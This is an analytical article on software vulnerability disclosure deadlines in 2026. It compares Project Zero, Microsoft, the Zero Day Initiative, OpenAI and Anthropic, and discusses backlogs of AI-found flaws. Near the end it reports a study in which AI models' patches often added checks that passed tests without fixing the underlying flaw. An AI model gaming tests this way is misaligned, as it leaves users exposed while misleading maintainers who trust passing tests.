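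If publication on day 30 makes a vendor work two and a half times as fast, in line with the estimate by Arora and colleagues, a fix otherwise due on day 80 would arrive on day 50, because the remaining 50 days of work would shrink to 20. In the simple model of exposed days, at the middle rate of rediscovery, the 30-day deadline would then break even with between 5 and 6 per cent of fixes arriving late, instead of about 2 per cent. At the highest rate, the figure would rise from 20 to about 50 per cent. Vendors missed day 30 for 67 per cent of the 2026 reports, so even in the most favourable case they would have to meet the deadline much more often.

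The study is also old, and it measures the effect of publication itself, not whether a threat to publish on day 30 works better than a threat to publish on day 90. Faster fixes for the flaws Project Zero reports wouldn't prove that the shorter deadline works better either, because vendors might fix those flaws sooner by neglecting flaws that others report. A proper test would need fix times for all the flaws reported to a vendor, and few vendors publish that data.

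### Can a fixed date work this time?

Willis acknowledged that the fixed date Project Zero tried in 2020 did not noticeably speed up vendors. The new policy rewards an early fix in the same way, by giving users more time to update before the details are published, but Project Zero now believes that this time is almost worthless. If Project Zero is right, vendors have even less reason to finish early than they did in 2020.

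Any improvement will therefore have to come from shortening the deadline, which the 2020 trial did not test. Vendors now have AI tools to help them write fixes, which they lacked in 2020, and they have known since November 2026 when each cut will come. Project Zero has promised shorter deadlines before without following through, but this time it has set dates.

The shorter deadline may also make fixes worse. According to Willis, the 2020 trial aimed for thorough patches as well as fast ones, but the 2026 policy aims for faster fixes, a smaller patch gap and a rule that software can apply. A vendor with 30 days has more reason to block only the reported attack without fixing the underlying flaw, and attackers who use AI to study each patch would have a good chance of noticing.

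## What is the case for longer or flexible deadlines, or for help with fixes instead?

A shorter deadline protects users only if vendors can meet it, and many may not be able to. Some flaws take months to fix properly, and some maintainers already have more reports than they can read. Microsoft says finders should wait for the fix before disclosing a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative allows four months, and OpenAI sets no fixed date. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer to help maintainers with the work.

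### Microsoft's case for waiting

In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft fixed it, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait. In *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Microsoft conceded that Google had kept to its announced timeline but complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

Microsoft argued that no single number of days suits every fix, because the time needed depends on how many versions of a product have the flaw and how much other software relies on the faulty code. Changing an online service is different from changing a decade-old platform on which tens of thousands of people have built applications. Microsoft also argued that waiting was safe. It had found that, across all vendors, attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix was out, but exploited flaws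 published before a fix far more often.

Microsoft gave no figures for either group. Attacks that use a secret flaw are hard to notice, so any count will be too low. The comparison may also be misleading, because some people publish a flaw early when it is easy to exploit or already in circulation. Even so, the claim was plausible in 2015, and RAND's later estimate that outsiders had found under 1 per cent of flaws after 90 days fits it well.

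Faster rediscovery could change that. The table shows the chance that attackers find a secret flaw before a given day, at each of the three rediscovery rates from the simple model of exposed days.

| Days kept secret | Rate of 6% a year | Rate of 14% a year | Rate of 77% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 90 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 30% |
| 120 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 216 | 3.4% | 8.3% | 58% |

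At the two lower rates, it is still fair to say that attackers would find "almost none" of the flaws during a 90-day wait. At the highest rate, they would find three in ten. Nobody has measured which of these rates is closest to the real one in 2026.

However, attackers don't exploit every flaw that is found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identified 442 CVE records for flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited two of those flaws. Like the other counts of exploited flaws, this one leaves out flaws still under embargo, but it suggests that Microsoft's claim about attacks may be more accurate than the assumption that flaws stay secret.

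Microsoft said in a 2015 post that it might itself warn the public about another company's unpatched flaw if the details were already known, if attackers were using it, or if the vendor did not reply. It disagreed with Google about vendors that are working on a fix and need more time. Its current policy, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, still gives the vendor the chance to offer "fully tested updates" or workarounds before anyone publishes details, and does not specify a number of days.

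Microsoft returned to the subject in May 2026 with *A shared responsibility*, after someone published six flaws in its products without telling it first. Microsoft called releasing working attack code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and those who enable them. The statement did not address people who report flaws privately and publish them when a deadline expires. Microsoft does not seem to have commented publicly on the 30-day plans, though they conflict with its policy.

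Other vendors see more danger in delay. JFrog, which makes tools for storing and distributing software, worked with OpenAI on flaws that an AI model had found. It wrote afterward that a vendor who waits weeks to act on such a flaw gives "a gift to attackers".

### The Zero Day Initiative's 120 days

The Zero Day Initiative has kept the longest fixed deadline of the well-known finders. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives responsive vendors 120 days to release a patch "or other corrective measure", and grants extensions only in rare circumstances. If a vendor ignores repeated attempts at contact, the Initiative may publish 15 business days after its first message.

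If the 120 days run out and the vendor has no reasonable explanation, the Initiative publishes a limited advisory that includes ways for users to protect themselves. This puts public pressure on the vendor while giving attackers less information than a full report would. Withholding the details probably protects users less than it used to, since Madhavapeddy found that an AI agent could locate related flaws from a rough description.

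The deadline is shorter when a vendor's earlier patch was faulty:

| State of the flaw after the faulty patch | Time for a new fix |
|---|---|
| Critical, with attacks detected or imminent | 30 days |
| Critical or high severity, with some protection from the first patch and no imminent attack | 60 days |
| All others | 90 days |

These shorter limits make sense if attackers study patches, because a faulty patch shows them where to look and leaves the flaw exploitable. They also give vendors a reason to fix the underlying cause the first time, which a short initial deadline may discourage them from doing.

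Trend Micro's customers face less risk during the four months than other users do. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *FAQs*, the company turns each confirmed flaw into filters that block attacks on its customers' systems before the vendor has a fix. It encrypts the filters and describes them only vaguely to avoid revealing the flaw. Trend Micro therefore has less to lose from a long embargo than the public does, although this alone doesn't make 120 days the wrong deadline.

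### When reports arrive faster than fixes

A deadline can make a vendor start sooner, but it doesn't give the vendor more engineers. Anthropic's figures show how far dealing with flaws has fallen behind finding them. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. According to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws by 8 October and had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviews, an increase of almost 9,000 candidates and a few hundred reviews in under four weeks.

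The reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the reviewed findings. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic blames limited capacity for many of the others. Disclosure deadlines don't cover flaws that the finder has not yet reported, so a flaw can wait in Anthropic's queue for months before its 30 days begin.

Maintainers also have a backlog of flaws to fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

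VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, presents this as a failure of the project, but the ledger clearly misses many fixes. Anthropic knows of 629 patches, and VulnCheck's own tally of 442 CVE records is twice the ledger's number. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even counting all 629 patches, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

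Large companies have more room to adapt. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to fix weaknesses the model had found. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, Microsoft told customers to expect larger monthly releases for some time. Krebs on Security reported that the October release fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than Microsoft had fixed in any previous year. Microsoft can evidently fix far more flaws than it used to, but the total does not measure how long each fix took or how many flaws remained unfixed.

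A volunteer project cannot expand in the same way, and it spends part of its time on reports that turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 whose status VulnCheck gives, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's reviewers had judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they checked to be real. However, they count a bug as real even if the maintainer would never treat it as a security problem, so curl's figures are more useful to a maintainer deciding how to spend their time.

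One remedy is to send reports more slowly. Anthropic agrees a pace with maintainers before it sends one project a large number of findings. If a project can fix ten flaws a month and a finder sends it 45 at once with a 30-day deadline, 35 become public without a fix. If the finder sends ten a month instead, the project can meet every deadline, but the maintainer doesn't hear of the last five flaws for four months.

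Pacing therefore moves the secret wait from the maintainer to the finder without shortening it. It spares the maintainer a pile of reports and lets the finder send the most dangerous ones first. VulnCheck warns that somebody else may find the remaining flaws in the meantime, and points out that the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. A rise that sudden looks more like overdue records being entered all at once than a wave of rediscovery, but rediscovery is still a real risk. A finder that paces its reports could at least publish how long flaws wait in its queue, since the official deadline doesn't include that time.

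### Flaws that nobody can fix in a month

Some fixes are slow however many people work on them. The operator of a power station or factory has to test each update to its control systems, because a fault could halt the plant, and then wait for a planned shutdown to install it and restart them. A flaw in a computer chip may be impossible to remove once the chip is sold, so chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies have to work around it together. To fix a flaw in a communications protocol, the shared rules by which programs exchange data, the people who maintain the standard must first agree on a change. Every program that uses the protocol then has to adopt the change in a way that ensures it can still communicate with the others.

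Anthropic's new policy lets it agree a separate timetable for such cases, and Project Zero waited 216 days before disclosing Spectre and Meltdown. But an extension gives time only to the vendor. Anthropic no longer expects flaws to stay private for months. At the highest rate in the table, attackers would have a 58 per cent chance of finding a given flaw within 216 days.

The right deadline therefore depends as much on what users can do without a fix as on how long the fix will take. A factory that can disconnect a vulnerable controller from the internet benefits from an early warning, especially if the fix will be slow. Someone whose phone has a flaw in its processor can do very little with a warning, so a long embargo is easier to defend for the phone than for the controller, even if both fixes take a year.

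Flexible deadlines also require someone to decide who gets extra time, and any vendor can call its fix complicated. Outsiders can fairly easily check whether an exception for a type of product or a change to a standard applies, but an exception for unusual complexity depends mostly on what the vendor tells the finder. Project Zero gave up its grace period partly because it no longer had time for such discussions.

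### OpenAI's plan for critical flaws

OpenAI has gone furthest towards deciding case by case. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) it wrote, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines". It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may go ahead without it if attackers are using the flaw, the vendor can't be reached, or the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. This avoids publishing an unfixed flaw just because a deadline has passed. But a vendor can't tell from the policy when OpenAI would publish without its consent, so it has no date to plan around and feels less pressure than it would under a fixed deadline.

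In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a fuller process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on a case in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
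2. Selected organisations get early notice. A Linux distributor might adapt the fix to older versions, while a security company writes rules that block attacks.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the plans for the fix and its publication are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

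The maintainers have the final say on who learns of the flaw early. Under the plan, they consider how many people an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers exploit it, a public code change reveals it, or slow progress increases the danger to users. OpenAI left the length of the embargo open and asked maintainers, researchers and operators for their views.

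The PHP flaws are among the strongest cases for a longer embargo, but they also show that an embargo is fragile, because others can find the same flaws. The security firm Calif found one critical flaw in August with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's October post *Patch the Planet* says that another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both of the flaws that were later fixed. The patches came out on 21 October, after about two months of coordination. If the work had taken as long under a strict 30-day deadline, the details would have been public for about a month before the patches. However, a shorter deadline might have sped up the work, and even Project Zero keeps an exception for harm on a very large scale.

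The PHP flaws nearly stayed secret until the patches were released. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model in some ways, but reports that it "broke down" at the moment of release. Companies rushed to install the patches, and many sites had gone offline beforehand as a precaution.

Each organisation that gets early notice can protect its own users, but it could also leak the information. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, a figure chosen only for illustration, telling 50 organisations would mean a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak, and telling 100 would mean 63 per cent. OpenAI asked for advice on this trade-off too. The process also takes a lot of work for a single set of flaws. OpenAI expects similar findings to "increase sharply", and a coalition that spends two months on PHP cannot do the same for thousands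 of smaller projects.

### Sending a fix with the report

If maintainers lack time, finders can do more of the work for them. In June, OpenAI announced *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers also remove duplicates and write patches beforehand, and that more than 30 projects had joined, including curl, Go and Python.

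Anthropic includes a patch or a temporary protection with its reports "where possible". It also offers funding, mostly as credits for using its models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, on top of $4 million in direct donations to open-source security groups. Credits can pay for more scans and draft patches but not for a maintainer's living costs, and clearing the backlog requires, above all, more people to check the results.

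Anthropic's opt-in scanner, by contrast, gives maintainers findings sooner but leaves them to check the reports, which come straight from the model with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service was built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Those projects may well benefit, but the scanner offers little to the ones furthest behind.

Supplied patches are also less reliable than they look. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to fix six serious and complicated flaws, varying how much the models could explore and test and how accurate the instructions were. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few did. The models often closed only some of the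 routes, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause.

The researchers chose hard cases, and both companies have since released stronger models, so AI can probably do better on an ordinary flaw today than the result suggests. The result still shows why passing the tests is not enough.

Writing the fix may not be the slowest step. In Schoen's figures for browsers, the wait for a release was about four times as long as the wait for a fix, so attaching a perfect patch to every report would have cut the total delay by at most about a fifth. Volunteer projects have no full-time security team, so they may spend a larger share of the time writing fixes, but someone still has to review the code, test it and get it to users.

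All this help is voluntary. Requiring a patch with every report would be hard to apply to closed software, because outsiders usually can't see or change the source code. It could also discourage people who are good at finding flaws but can't fix them, and some might publish or sell what they found instead. A milder rule would set a short deadline only when finders supply a tested fix, and a longer one otherwise. That would give finders a reason to attach hasty patches, so maintainers would need the right to reject a bad patch and get the longer deadline back.

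### Protecting users before the fix

A vendor can sometimes protect users within hours by switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking the kind of input that triggers the flaw, and then take longer to fix the flaw properly. Under their policies, Microsoft and the Zero Day Initiative both accept such measures as a legitimate response to a report. A company with too few engineers may have no other way to protect users within 30 days.

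The protection is often partial. A filter may miss an attack written in a slightly different form, and switching off a feature harms the people who rely on it. Many PHP sites took the most extreme version of this step and went offline. A public workaround can also reveal the flaw, because attackers who read an instruction to disable one image format know which code to examine. Vendors can avoid some of that risk if they can change the setting remotely on every device, as they can for an online service. If each customer has to make the change, attackers see the warning at the same time as customers do.
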